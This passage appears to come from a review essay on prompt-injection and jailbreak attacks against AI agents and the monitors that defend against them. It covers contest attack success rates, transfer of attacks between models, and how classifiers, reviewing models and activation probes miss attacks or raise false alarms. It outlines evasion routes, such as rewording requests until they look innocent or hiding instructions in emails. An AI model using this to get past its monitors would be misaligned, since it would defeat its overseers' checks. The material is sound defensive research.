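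Jain and colleagues found the same asymmetry between Gemini and GPT-5.4. When they replayed 62 successful attack sequences word for word, they worked again on the original model in 67% of trials and on a different model in 12%. Sequences found on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those found on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

Some attacks worked in other scenarios with hardly any changes. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of nearly identical texts, and each group succeeded in at least three scenarios. The largest group, written entirely by one participant, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

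### An upper bound with exceptions

Participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote an attack, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Outside a contest, an attacker would usually have to guess both. The organisers also asked vendors that run filters in front of their models to switch them off. Because their threat model is so permissive, Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, and say the results do not represent the frequency of attacks in the real world.

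They are right about frequency, but the rates are an upper bound only in terms of what the attacker knows. The rates average experts with beginners and include every failed experiment, so someone who already has a working attack succeeds much more often. When the researchers sent attacks again to the Claude and GPT models they had beaten, at least half worked again. The contest also did not let attackers escalate over several turns.

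### Newer models and other contests

Developers have since replaced the models in this contest, and Gray Swan plans to hold new contests regularly. In an earlier contest, which Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) succeeded against 22 models. That rate is close to the later 3.2%, but the two rates don't show whether models improved, because the contests used different scenarios and models and the earlier one did not require concealment.

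The most recent figures come from a benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the two government institutes. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, it has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely, and it replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had almost stopped failing. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the results from July 2026. The chance of at least one attack succeeding in 15 attempts was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The best model from another company was Muse Spark at 16.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%, hardly better than GPT-5.5 at 20.8%.

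A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time on Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time on Sol. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, at least one of 15 independent attempts on Sol would have succeeded 38% of the time instead of the observed 20%, so Sol's failures must be concentrated in certain scenarios.

These are large improvements against stored attacks, but they don't show how well a person who studied Opus 5 could attack it. The results also come from Anthropic, which makes the model. Gray Swan gives each participating developer the attacks that worked on its models, and the developer can train on them, as it can on any published test set.

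Opus 4.5 is an example of how much a single model's figures can vary between tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the model's results on another Gray Swan benchmark, which consists of particularly strong attacks. The table compares them with the results from the 2026 competition paper.

| What the percentage counts | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
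| Successful attempts in the competition | 0.5% |
| Competition scenarios in which it failed at least once | 35% |
| Selected successful attacks from all models, sent to it once | 2.5% |
| Strong attacks, 1 attempt | 4.7% |
| Strong attacks, at least one success in 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| Strong attacks, at least one success in 100 attempts | 63% |

A company could truthfully advertise the first figure, and a critic could truthfully quote the last.

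Other groups have used public contests to build tests that anyone can repeat. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, collected 194,331 distinct attacks from players of an online game, who targeted ten kinds of agent, each at three levels of protection. The researchers used these attacks to build the b3 benchmark, which simulates only the model call in which the attack takes effect, so testers don't need to reproduce the whole agent. They compared 34 models and found that reasoning made models more secure, but size had no clear relation to security. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, also released a dataset from a contest in which people adapted their attacks.

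In such contests, people tailor their attacks to the models they are attacking. If a tester later reuses those attacks on a new model, they become a fixed test set, though probably a stronger one than attacks that were never adapted to any model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the American institute that took part in the Gray Swan study, argues that security tests therefore have to keep changing.

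### The worst case and the typical attacker

One objection to adaptive tests is that they overstate the risk. Nasr and colleagues, for example, asked only whether each defence could be broken, regardless of the effort required. Few people who want to read a stranger's email will run a search program to do it, and a firm that plans for one who does may give up a useful product to avoid an attack that never happens.

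A public challenge in 2026 partly supports this view. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, describes how Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Opus 4.6 and had written instructions not to disclose credentials or obey commands in emails. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. If all the attempts had been equally likely to succeed, the success rate would almost certainly be below 0.05%. However, the same model revealed a password in half of Jain and colleagues' contests.

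The two results are compatible. The tasks and instructions were different, and people in the email challenge made an average of three attempts each, so few can have refined an attack over many tries. The challenge is good evidence of how one well-instructed assistant fares against casual attackers. Willison still advises against giving an agent the ability to do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

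Defenders of adaptive testing reply that a security claim has to hold against anyone who might attack. A company that says its filter prevents prompt injection is claiming that it also stops people who keep trying after three emails. Attackers also share what they find. The participant whose attacks worked in 21 scenarios had to be skilled, but anyone who obtained those attacks could send them.

The attacks in these tests also often took little effort. The search attacker typically needed 37 queries to beat Meta SecAlign with Spotlighting. A thief could run those queries on his own account and email the firm only the version that worked. The replays by Jain and colleagues suggest that much of this preparation would carry over if the firm used the same model.

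The search attacker saw how the target responded and knew the user's task. The thief can rehearse, but he doesn't know whether the employee will ask for a summary, a reply or a search for invoices, or what else will be in the inbox. An attack he has perfected for one request may fail on another, so his chance of success on the firm's assistant is probably lower than in a test that gives him the whole conversation. None of these studies measured how much lower.

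Which test a firm needs depends on the decision it has to make. The worst case matters most when deciding whether the assistant may send confidential files without approval, because a single skilled thief is enough to cause the loss. To estimate how many incidents a filter will prevent in a year, the firm needs to know who is attacking. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters which fail against their attackers can still be useful against unsophisticated ones.

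Suppose the firm receives 1,000 hostile emails a year, all of which would succeed without a filter. Of these, 990 copy published attacks and 10 come from attackers who adapt. A filter that stops 98% of the copies and none of the others lets through about 30 emails. It prevents 97% of the thefts, even though it would stop nothing in an adaptive test. If half of the emails came from attackers who adapt, the same filter would let through 510.

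## Monitors that read prompts, outputs and tool calls

The filter in that example read only hostile emails, so it could not raise a false alarm. In use, it would read all of the firm's mail, and its value would depend as much on how it handles harmless messages as on how it handles hostile ones.

### Where a monitor can sit

As in the email example, an operator can monitor the input, the output or each tool call. Within the input, the operator can monitor the user's request separately from the emails, web pages and documents that the assistant retrieves.

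*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared monitors against jailbreaks and found that whether a monitor reads the input or the output affects both speed and accuracy. The same monitor caused more delay on the output, because it had to wait for the model to finish writing. An input monitor can save time, since the model never has to answer a request that the monitor blocks. But an output monitor has more information. WildGuard, an open reviewing model, flagged more than 10% of a set of harmless but alarming-sounding requests when it read only the request, and under 5% when it also read the reply.

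### Four kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor searches for fixed patterns, such as phrases common in known attacks. It is fast, and anyone can see why it flagged a message, but it misses attacks with new wording. A related method flags text to which a language model assigns very low probability. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, this method caught 38 of 100 attacks that add a computed string of near-gibberish, and none from eight other kinds of attack.

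A small classifier learns from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. It gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and the operator flags any text that scores above a threshold.

A second language model can review text using written instructions on what to flag, and it can explain its verdict. It usually needs far more memory than a small classifier, and an attacker might try to inject instructions into the reviewer too. Wang and colleagues sent 203 prompt injections to five reviewers built to catch jailbreaks. None of the reviewers abandoned its task, but they missed between 51% and 91% of the injections. One likely reason is that an injection doesn't have to ask for anything that sounds harmful.

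Rules on permitted actions limit what a model can do, without trying to recognise an attack. *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (Chen, Aranda and colleagues, 2026) mentions access controls, lists of allowed and forbidden items, and software that restricts how a model uses its tools. The firm could forbid its email assistant to send files outside the firm without an employee's approval. This rule would stop the theft of the contract however the attacker worded the email, but it would also interrupt every employee who wants to send a file to a client. It wouldn't stop an injection that makes the assistant leave an urgent message out of its summary, because that attack needs no forbidden action.

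The trials below mostly concern the kinds that judge text.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are attacks, and that a monitor catches 90% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so only about 0.9% of the flagged requests are attacks.

With a base rate $b$, a detection rate $Se$ and a false positive rate $f$, the general formula is

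$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{b\,Se}{b\,Se + (1-b)\,f}.$$

| False positive rate | Alarms | Real attacks among them | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,089 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,090 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 190 | 90 | 47% |

Catching all 100 attacks instead of 90 would only raise the share of alarms that are real attacks from 0.9% to 1.0%. At two minutes per alarm, one person would need more than eight working weeks to check the 10,089 alarms.

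Many test sets contain about as many attacks as harmless texts. On such a set, 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. A high share of correct alarms in a trial is therefore almost no evidence of a high share in use.

A low false positive rate is also hard to prove. By the same arithmetic as for zero successes, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless requests without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 0.1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%. Those requests have to resemble the operator's own traffic.

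One remedy is to send everything that a fast monitor flags to a slower reviewer. If the reviewer also catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, 81 real attacks and 100 false alarms remain, so 45% of the final alarms are real. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, but a harmless message that resembles an attack will often trigger both.

### Small classifiers on unfamiliar attacks

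Meta's Prompt Guard 2 consists of two small open classifiers, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested both, along with a similar detector from ProtectAI. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of 399 harmless prompts from one public collection, then used the same threshold on attacks from other collections.

The three detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the collection. All three tended to miss instructions at the end of an email or table that told the model to change how it answers, for example by replying in a cipher or another language.

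The missed attacks had an average score of 0.01 or lower in every group, so at most one in ten can have scored above 0.1. An operator therefore couldn't catch many of them by lowering the threshold a little or by sending borderline messages to a reviewer.

To find the cause, Biswas wrote harmful-sounding and innocent-sounding instructions and presented each one both alone and inside a document. The detectors responded mainly to harmful-sounding content and hardly at all to whether the instruction was inside a document. Biswas also ran the injections on two small Qwen models, and the detectors had missed most of the ones that worked.

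This evidence is limited because the group of reply-changing instructions contained only 150 attacks, and a reply in a cipher is a milder harm than a stolen contract. The 1% false positive rate is also rough, because it is based on about four flagged prompts.

Developers can overlook such weaknesses if they draw training and test examples from the same collections. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained activation classifiers, which read a model's internal activity, on 18 combined collections of attacks and harmless text. When Fomin split the examples randomly between training and testing, the classifiers scored the attack higher than the harmless text in 99.6% of pairs. The figure fell to 91.2% when Fomin tested them on a collection left out of training.

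The classifiers had partly learned to recognise where a text came from. Eleven of the collections contained only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier could label those texts correctly by recognising their source. A separate classifier trained to identify the source was correct 96.6% of the time. Text classifiers trained on pooled collections can learn to do the same. One of the harmless collections consisted of emails from Enron, and a monitor that has learned to treat business email as harmless would protect an email assistant poorly.

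The damage can be much greater when a detector is trained on a single collection. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compares two detectors trained this way and tested on other collections. The older design wrongly flagged 47% of harmless texts on average and missed 17% of attacks, while the new one wrongly flagged 33% and missed 26%, so neither would be usable on the firm's mail.

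Classifiers can detect new attacks that resemble the ones they were trained on. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) describes tests that each left one type of jailbreak out of the training data. Detection stayed nearly perfect for three types that closely resembled others in the training data. It fell most for appeals to the model's ethics, which least resembled the other types.

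### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, had a model write training data to address a shortage of varied examples. They wanted to stop users from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They began with a "constitution", a written list of forbidden and permitted topics. It might forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals and permit explanations of school chemistry.

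A model that had not been trained to refuse then wrote requests and replies on both kinds of topic. The researchers created more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They also added machine-written attacks and a large pool of harmless text from contractors.

They trained two language models on this material. The input classifier scores the whole request. The output classifier gives a new score after every token of the reply, estimating whether the complete reply will turn out to be harmful. If $s_t$ is the score after token $t$, the system cuts the reply off at the first token where

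$$s_t > \text{threshold}.$$

The user can therefore start reading a reply before it is finished. But a single high score at any point stops the reply, so a long harmless reply is more likely to be stopped by mistake than a short one.

Anthropic paid people to attack a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to find one method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives, although nine contained more than six. Many successes came from rewording a question until it was nearly innocent, or making the reply so long that the judge found enough relevant facts in it.

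The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. For a second version, the researchers expanded the list of permitted topics and reset the two thresholds to the pair that blocked the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on over-refusal. One limit allowed the refusal rate to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

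This version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used methods left out of its training data. The same model without classifiers blocked 14%. In 5,000 conversations from real traffic, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Running the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%.

People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, which refused nearly half of all requests, but the version with the low refusal rate faced only machine-assembled attempts on ten questions. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the human attacks against an improved system and found a lower success rate than for the prototype, but the attackers had not designed those attacks to beat the improved system.

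Even a 0.38-point increase in refusals is large when attacks are rare. In a million conversations with 100 attacks, it would mean about 3,800 extra refusals and 95 blocked attacks, so about 2% of the blocked conversations would be attacks. Anthropic could reasonably accept this for weapons, because a wrongly refused user loses one answer, but a firm whose staff had to investigate each blocked conversation might not.

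### Thirteen monitors against nine jailbreaks

Wang and colleagues compared monitors from different makers under the same conditions. They tested 13 set-ups on two open models with nine kinds of jailbreak, and GPT-4o judged whether each attack had produced a fully harmful answer. They measured false positives on 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmless requests that sound alarming. They also recorded the added delay and memory. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over the nine attacks:

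| Monitor | What it reads | Attacks that passed the monitor | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 23.7% |
| Prompt Guard (small classifier) | Request | 59.7% | 16.3% |
| Llama Guard (reviewing model) | Request | 70.4% | 22.7% |
| Llama Guard | Request and reply | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| GuardReasoner (reviewing model that reasons first) | Request | 28.0% | 13.5% |
| GuardReasoner | Request and reply | 14.1% | 14.1% |

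The third column is misleading because, for monitors that read the reply, it counts only harmful replies that got through, so it always equals the last column. Llama Guard did almost nothing in either position. Its score appears to improve from 70.4% to 22.5% when it reads the reply, but an output monitor that never flagged anything would score 23.7%.

Detection rates also differ widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. Prompt Guard flagged all 1,000 jailbreaks that people had shared online, but missed 94% of two kinds of machine-generated attack and all 315 harmful requests in Bengali. The shared jailbreaks were already public when Meta released Prompt Guard, so Meta may have trained it on them.

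The monitors that protected best tended to have greater drawbacks. GuardReasoner took the longest to check requests and used the most memory. SelfDefend, which uses a second model to look for harmful parts of a request, wrongly flagged 22.1% of the alarming-sounding requests. No monitor wrongly flagged more than 8.3% of the ordinary instructions.

Wang and colleagues gave five measures equal weight in their overall ranking. Prompt Guard came first, even though it missed most attacks, because it was fast, small and raised few false alarms. GuardReasoner, when it read only requests, allowed the fewest successful attacks but came last. Operators would do better to decide for themselves how much harm a missed attack, a false alarm and half a second of delay would each do than to use this ranking. The study tested the original versions of Prompt Guard and Llama Guard, so its figures don't describe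 their successors.

### Injections from real web pages

The largest recent trial of monitors used injections found on real websites, whereas researchers invent most test injections. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected them from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Perplexity, which makes such an agent, led the work.

The researchers started with about 1.09 million suspicious pages, which the agent's own classifier had flagged or which matched one of 25 text patterns. Three models each checked every page twice, and the researchers kept only the 5.3% of pages that were labeled as injections in at least four of the six checks. The classifier alone had flagged about 603,000 pages, so even if it had found every confirmed injection, only about one in ten of its alarms would have been real. The models that checked the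 pages also make mistakes, but this is direct evidence that most alarms in real traffic are false.

The finished benchmark has 38,675 pairs of pages, including some from an earlier benchmark. The two pages in each pair are identical except that only one contains an injection, so a monitor can't succeed by recognising the topic or the website. The pages cover 12 kinds of website, such as news, forums and shared documents. A model rewrote the pages to remove private information but left the injections unchanged.

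The benchmark provides web pages in four forms that agents read: HTML source code, Markdown (a simplified text version), the accessibility tree (an outline made for screen readers) and a screenshot. The researchers gave 16 models the same instructions for spotting injections. They also trained a small text detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on part of the benchmark. The detection rates below are calculated from their published accuracy and false positive rates.

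| Monitor | HTML: attacks detected | HTML: false positives | Markdown: attacks detected | Markdown: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% | 94% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | 97% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% | 97% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% | 77% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% | 16% | 6.5% |

If one page in 10,000 contained an injection, GPT-6 Astra would find about 97 of the 100 injections in a million HTML pages but raise about 143,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be real. Different instructions might make it flag fewer pages. Claude Opus 5.5, also a strong model, has a much lower false positive rate but misses more attacks.

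BrowseSafe-Guard has the best balance and costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 or more for the leading commercial models. But its test pages were made the same way as its training pages. The injection is also the only text on a page that the rewriting model didn't change, so the detector may have learned to notice a change of style. Testing it on pages from another source would show whether it did.

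The format of a page affects which attacks a monitor detects, even when the full injection is present. In Markdown, attacks that told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions were only 4 percentage points harder to detect, while those that gave it a new role or preference were 14 to 16 points harder. On screenshots, an image version of BrowseSafe-Guard did nearly as well as the text detector did on Markdown, but GPT-5.4 nano did far worse than it did on text. Operators therefore have to test a monitor on the page format their agent reads.

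The benchmark includes many languages but is a weak test of most of them. About 89% of the injections are at least partly in English, often on pages in another language. The test set has only 17 injections in Japanese and 18 in Korean, out of 9,175, so a detector could miss all of these with little effect on its overall score.

Chen and colleagues also had 15 of the models carry out a task on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page when asked to look for attacks. A separate review can therefore catch injections that an agent follows while working, but only with the false positive rates given above.

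Finally, they put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The original injections succeeded on 4.0% of 1,024 tasks without the monitor and 1.4% with it. On clean pages, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 97.9% to 91.2%. If one page in 10,000 were hostile, the monitor would cause about 66,000 failures per million tasks and prevent fewer than three attacks. A stricter threshold would improve this tradeoff. On Markdown, one such setting cut false positives from 7.4% to 0.9% and detection from 94% to about 84%. The tradeoff would also be better against attackers who adapt, since they succeed far more often than the original injections did.

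### Missing attacks and innocent lookalikes

Labelled trials can only include attacks that somebody recognised. An injection that got past both Perplexity's classifier and its 25 patterns would not be in BrowseSafe++, so the benchmark probably overstates how well monitors detect injections across the web. New attacks also keep appearing. The researchers had recorded 481 combinations of attack type, position on the page and goal by the end of 2025, and they found 133 more by September 2026.

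Operators can look for missed attacks by reading a random sample of the requests the monitor passed, but this takes a lot of reading when attacks are rare. In the example with a million requests, the monitor misses 10 attacks and passes about 990,000 requests, so a reviewer would have to read about 99,000 of them on average to find one missed attack. The true base rate of attacks stays uncertain for the same reason.

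Harm spread over a conversation is as hard to catch as a leak spread over many replies, and a test set of single messages will not reveal the problem. Wang and colleagues included an attack that adapts over several turns. On Llama 3 8B, it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the monitors, including those that read replies as well as requests, and 64% of the time against the best one.

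Some harmless text is also much harder to classify than the harmless examples in a typical test set. Suppose the firm's IT department emails all staff a warning that quotes the hidden instruction from the stranger's message. A monitor that reads only the quoted words cannot tell the warning from the attack. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes a test that includes harmless prompts with attack-like wording to expose this kind of over-blocking.

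A monitor's false positive rate can be higher for some users than its average across all users. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. At the firm, a monitor that wrongly flags one message in 1,000 overall might wrongly flag a large share of the security team's mail, because its members write about attacks every day.

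## Monitors that read internal activity or put test questions to the model

A monitor that reads only text has to judge from the wording what the text will do to the model. Other monitors use a model's own reaction to the text. An activation classifier reads the numbers that a model computes while it processes a conversation. An active check gives a model the untrusted text together with a small test and inspects the answer. (The gauge for detecting leaks falls between these two kinds, because it reads the probabilities that the model assigns to a fixed sentence.)

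### How an activation classifier works

For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations. In a mid-sized model this list has about 4,000 entries per layer. To build a classifier, a developer runs labelled conversations through the model, records the activations $a$, and finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that the score

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

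is close to 1 for attacks and close to 0 for harmless conversations. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The simplest choice for $w$ is the average activations for attacks minus the average for harmless text. Many papers call the result a "linear probe".

The model computes the activations anyway, so scoring a new conversation takes little extra work. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a classifier reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

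### Jailbreaks on eight open models

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, looked for signs of jailbreaks in the activations of eight open models, including versions of GPT-J, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. They compressed each prompt's activations into 20 numbers and trained a separate classifier for each layer on a public collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The two groups were easy to separate even in the early layers of all the models. The paper reports its results as F1 scores, which combine the share of jailbreaks found with the share of alarms that were correct, so they don't show the false positive rate.

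The researchers then used the classifiers to interrupt jailbreaks. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training and skipped every layer whose classifier put the probability of a jailbreak above 70%. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted the replies to 6 of 100 harmless prompts. A jailbreak counted as stopped if the reply was harmless or incoherent, so the 78 may include some that would have failed anyway.

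The test jailbreaks came from the same collection as the training jailbreaks, and most told the model to play a character or ignore its rules. The study did not include attacks computed by a program, so it shows that familiar jailbreaks leave a trace but does not show that new kinds do.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic uses an activation classifier in Constitutional Classifiers++, the successor to its Constitutional Classifiers. Attackers had got past the first version by disguising requests and replies so that neither looked harmful on its own. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the conversation. This took about 50% more computation, so they looked for a way to screen most of the traffic with less.

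They trained an activation classifier on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. Each training conversation had one label, harmful or harmless, but the classifier has to give a score after every token. A conversation that ends in weapons advice may begin with ordinary chemistry, and training the classifier to call that opening harmful would cause false alarms. The researchers dealt with this in two ways. They averaged the raw score over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token couldn't trigger an alarm, and they weighted the training error at each position $t$ by

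$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{u} e^{\bar z_u}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged raw score. If the scores at three positions are −3, −3 and 2, the third gets almost 99% of the weight. In a harmful conversation, the classifier can therefore call the opening harmless at almost no penalty. In a harmless conversation, the most confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight. This suits a system in which one alarm ends the reply.

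The researchers tested the classifier on about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to attack earlier systems, none of whom had contributed training data. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. That nearly matched a separate monitor built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although the activation classifier flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the two monitors' scores worked better than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes.

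In the finished system, the activation classifier reads every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku monitor. A weighted average of their two scores then determines whether the system refuses. For a month starting in December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, which scores traffic without acting on it. The activation classifier sent about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku monitor, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic.

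The 0.05% refusal rate includes any real attacks, so it is not a measured false positive rate, but the false positive rate can't be much higher. The first version refused 0.38%. The activation classifier doesn't account for the improvement, since a two-stage system without one would have refused 0.036%. Adding the classifier cut the computation that system needed to about an eighth.

Paid attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the finished system. They found one method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and none that worked on all eight. Against the first generation, attackers had found 13 such methods in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 such methods on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The new system is probably at least as robust as the old one, but this comparison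 alone doesn't establish that it is better. These figures come from Anthropic and cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Detecting the position of an injection

Activation classifiers can also screen the emails and web pages that an agent reads. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) say in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that Anthropic does this in many of its products. They study what such classifiers learn from the usual training data.

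Six open models served as agents in AgentDojo, the simulated office. The usual method takes attack examples from the moments just after the agent has read an injection, and harmless examples from other moments in the same attacked runs. The two groups therefore also differ in how far the conversation has gone and how much text the agent has just read.

Kale and Vishwanath tested how well those differences alone could identify an attack by training a classifier on seven numbers, such as the count of messages so far and the length of the latest tool output. Without access to the text or the model, it scored the attack above the harmless example in 96% to 98% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The activation classifiers did so in 97% to 100% of pairs.

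The researchers then changed one thing at a time. In the case of the stranger's email, their three comparisons would be:

- A clean twin, which is the same request at the same point in the conversation, with the hidden instruction removed from the email.
- A look-alike, in which a harmless notice replaces the instruction but keeps its formatting.
- A harmless instruction to a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop.

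The usual classifiers ranked a median of 87% of pairs correctly against clean twins, down from 99% in the usual test. At the default threshold of 0.5, they flagged most of the harmless cases. The remedy was to add clean twins and look-alikes to the training data as harmless examples. The table gives the median share of each kind of text that the classifiers flagged on new tasks in applications they had trained on.

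| Classifier | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions | Attacks in plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual classifier and data | 80% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| New classifier, usual data | 59% | 95% | 81% | 97% |
| New classifier, matched data | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% |

Most of the improvement came from the data. Still, a monitor that flags a third of harmless instructions would raise many false alarms in an office, where colleagues often give each other instructions.

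An operator can also avoid many false alarms by raising the threshold. At a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the new classifier trained on matched data caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 91% when it was trained on the usual data. The shortcut therefore does the most harm at the default threshold. If 1% of tool outputs carried an attack, the usual classifier at that threshold would send 315,000 of every million outputs to a second check, compared with 74,000 for the new one trained on matched data.

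The remedy worked less well in applications the classifiers had not seen. False alarms on clean twins fell to 6%, but the new classifier flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold, compared with 95% for the usual classifier. Its scores were lower overall in new applications, so an operator would have to reset the threshold.

Reading the model's activity may also add less than it seems to. A simple word-based classifier trained on the same matched data separated attacks from their clean counterparts at least as well as the activation classifier did. However, it was worse at catching plain-text attacks, and its threshold did not carry over to new applications, where it caught 38% of successful attacks, compared with 82% for the activation classifier. AgentDojo's attacks also reuse the same few account numbers and addresses, which any classifier could memorise.

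### Detecting the topic of a request

Jailbreak monitors have a similar problem with legitimate work on dangerous subjects. A request to spread a malicious program and a request to analyse it after a break-in share much of their vocabulary. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested whether activation classifiers could tell such requests apart, using 450 pairs that a language model drafted and Schwarz reviewed by hand. Each pair has one harmful and one harmless request on the same topic, with similar phrasing.

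Schwarz trained a classifier for each of five open models on 100 harmful requests and 100 everyday ones. On a broad test, the classifiers ranked at least 99.6% of pairs correctly. On the main set of 70 matched pairs, this fell to between 70% and 86%, depending on the model. (These percentages compare every harmful request with every harmless one, including those from other pairs.)

The effect on users would be worse than the ranking suggests. With thresholds from the broad data, the classifiers caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the main set but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, they blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. With the same thresholds, they blocked at most 1.2% of XSTest, a standard set of harmless requests that sound alarming, so an operator who had checked false positives only on XSTest would have expected almost none.

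The classifiers picked up some of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, scoring the harmful request higher in 83% to 93% of matched pairs. But a harmless request on one topic often scored higher than a harmful request on another, so no single threshold separated the two kinds well. Even after Schwarz reset the threshold using matched pairs, the average of the two error rates was between 23% and 33%. Three other types of classifier trained on the broad data blocked fewer harmless requests, at most 21%, but caught only 20% to 67% of harmful ones.

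Training on matched pairs solved most of the problem in the three models where Schwarz tried it. Activation classifiers then ranked at least 98% of held-out pairs correctly, and at least 93% in two other sets of matched pairs. However, a classifier that only counted words ranked 95% correctly after the same training, and adding activations to a text classifier gave no clear improvement. When trained on the broad data, word-based classifiers had scored only 54% to 57%, far worse than activation classifiers. As with injections, the results depended heavily on the choice of training examples.

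The test used requests with no jailbreak added, and two of the five models were versions with altered refusal behaviour. Schwarz was also the only person who labelled the pairs, but GPT-5.6 Sol judged the 900 requests separately and agreed with 94% of the labels. Leaving out the disputed pairs hardly changed the results.

### Ignoring the rule

Some monitors check text against a rule that the operator supplies. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such monitors use the rule at all. The paper covers compliance with regulations such as data protection law, not attacks, but a monitor would also have to use the supplied rule to enforce a company's own policy on what an assistant may send out.

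One activation classifier read a rule and a scenario, and ranked 95.2% of violations above compliant cases. When retrained without the rule, it ranked 95.5% correctly. Substituting a rule from an unrelated field made no difference either. Removing the scenario cut the figure to 56%, so the classifier was recognising scenarios that sound like violations rather than applying the rule.

That could partly be the fault of the test data, since a scenario in which a company loses medical records breaks almost any rule. So the researchers built a second test from 200 sets of two rules and two scenarios, in which neither the rule nor the scenario gives away the answer. An example in the same style would be:

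| | Rule: delete records within 90 days | Rule: keep records for at least 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Company deletes after 400 days | Violation | Compliant |
| Company deletes after 30 days | Compliant | Violation |

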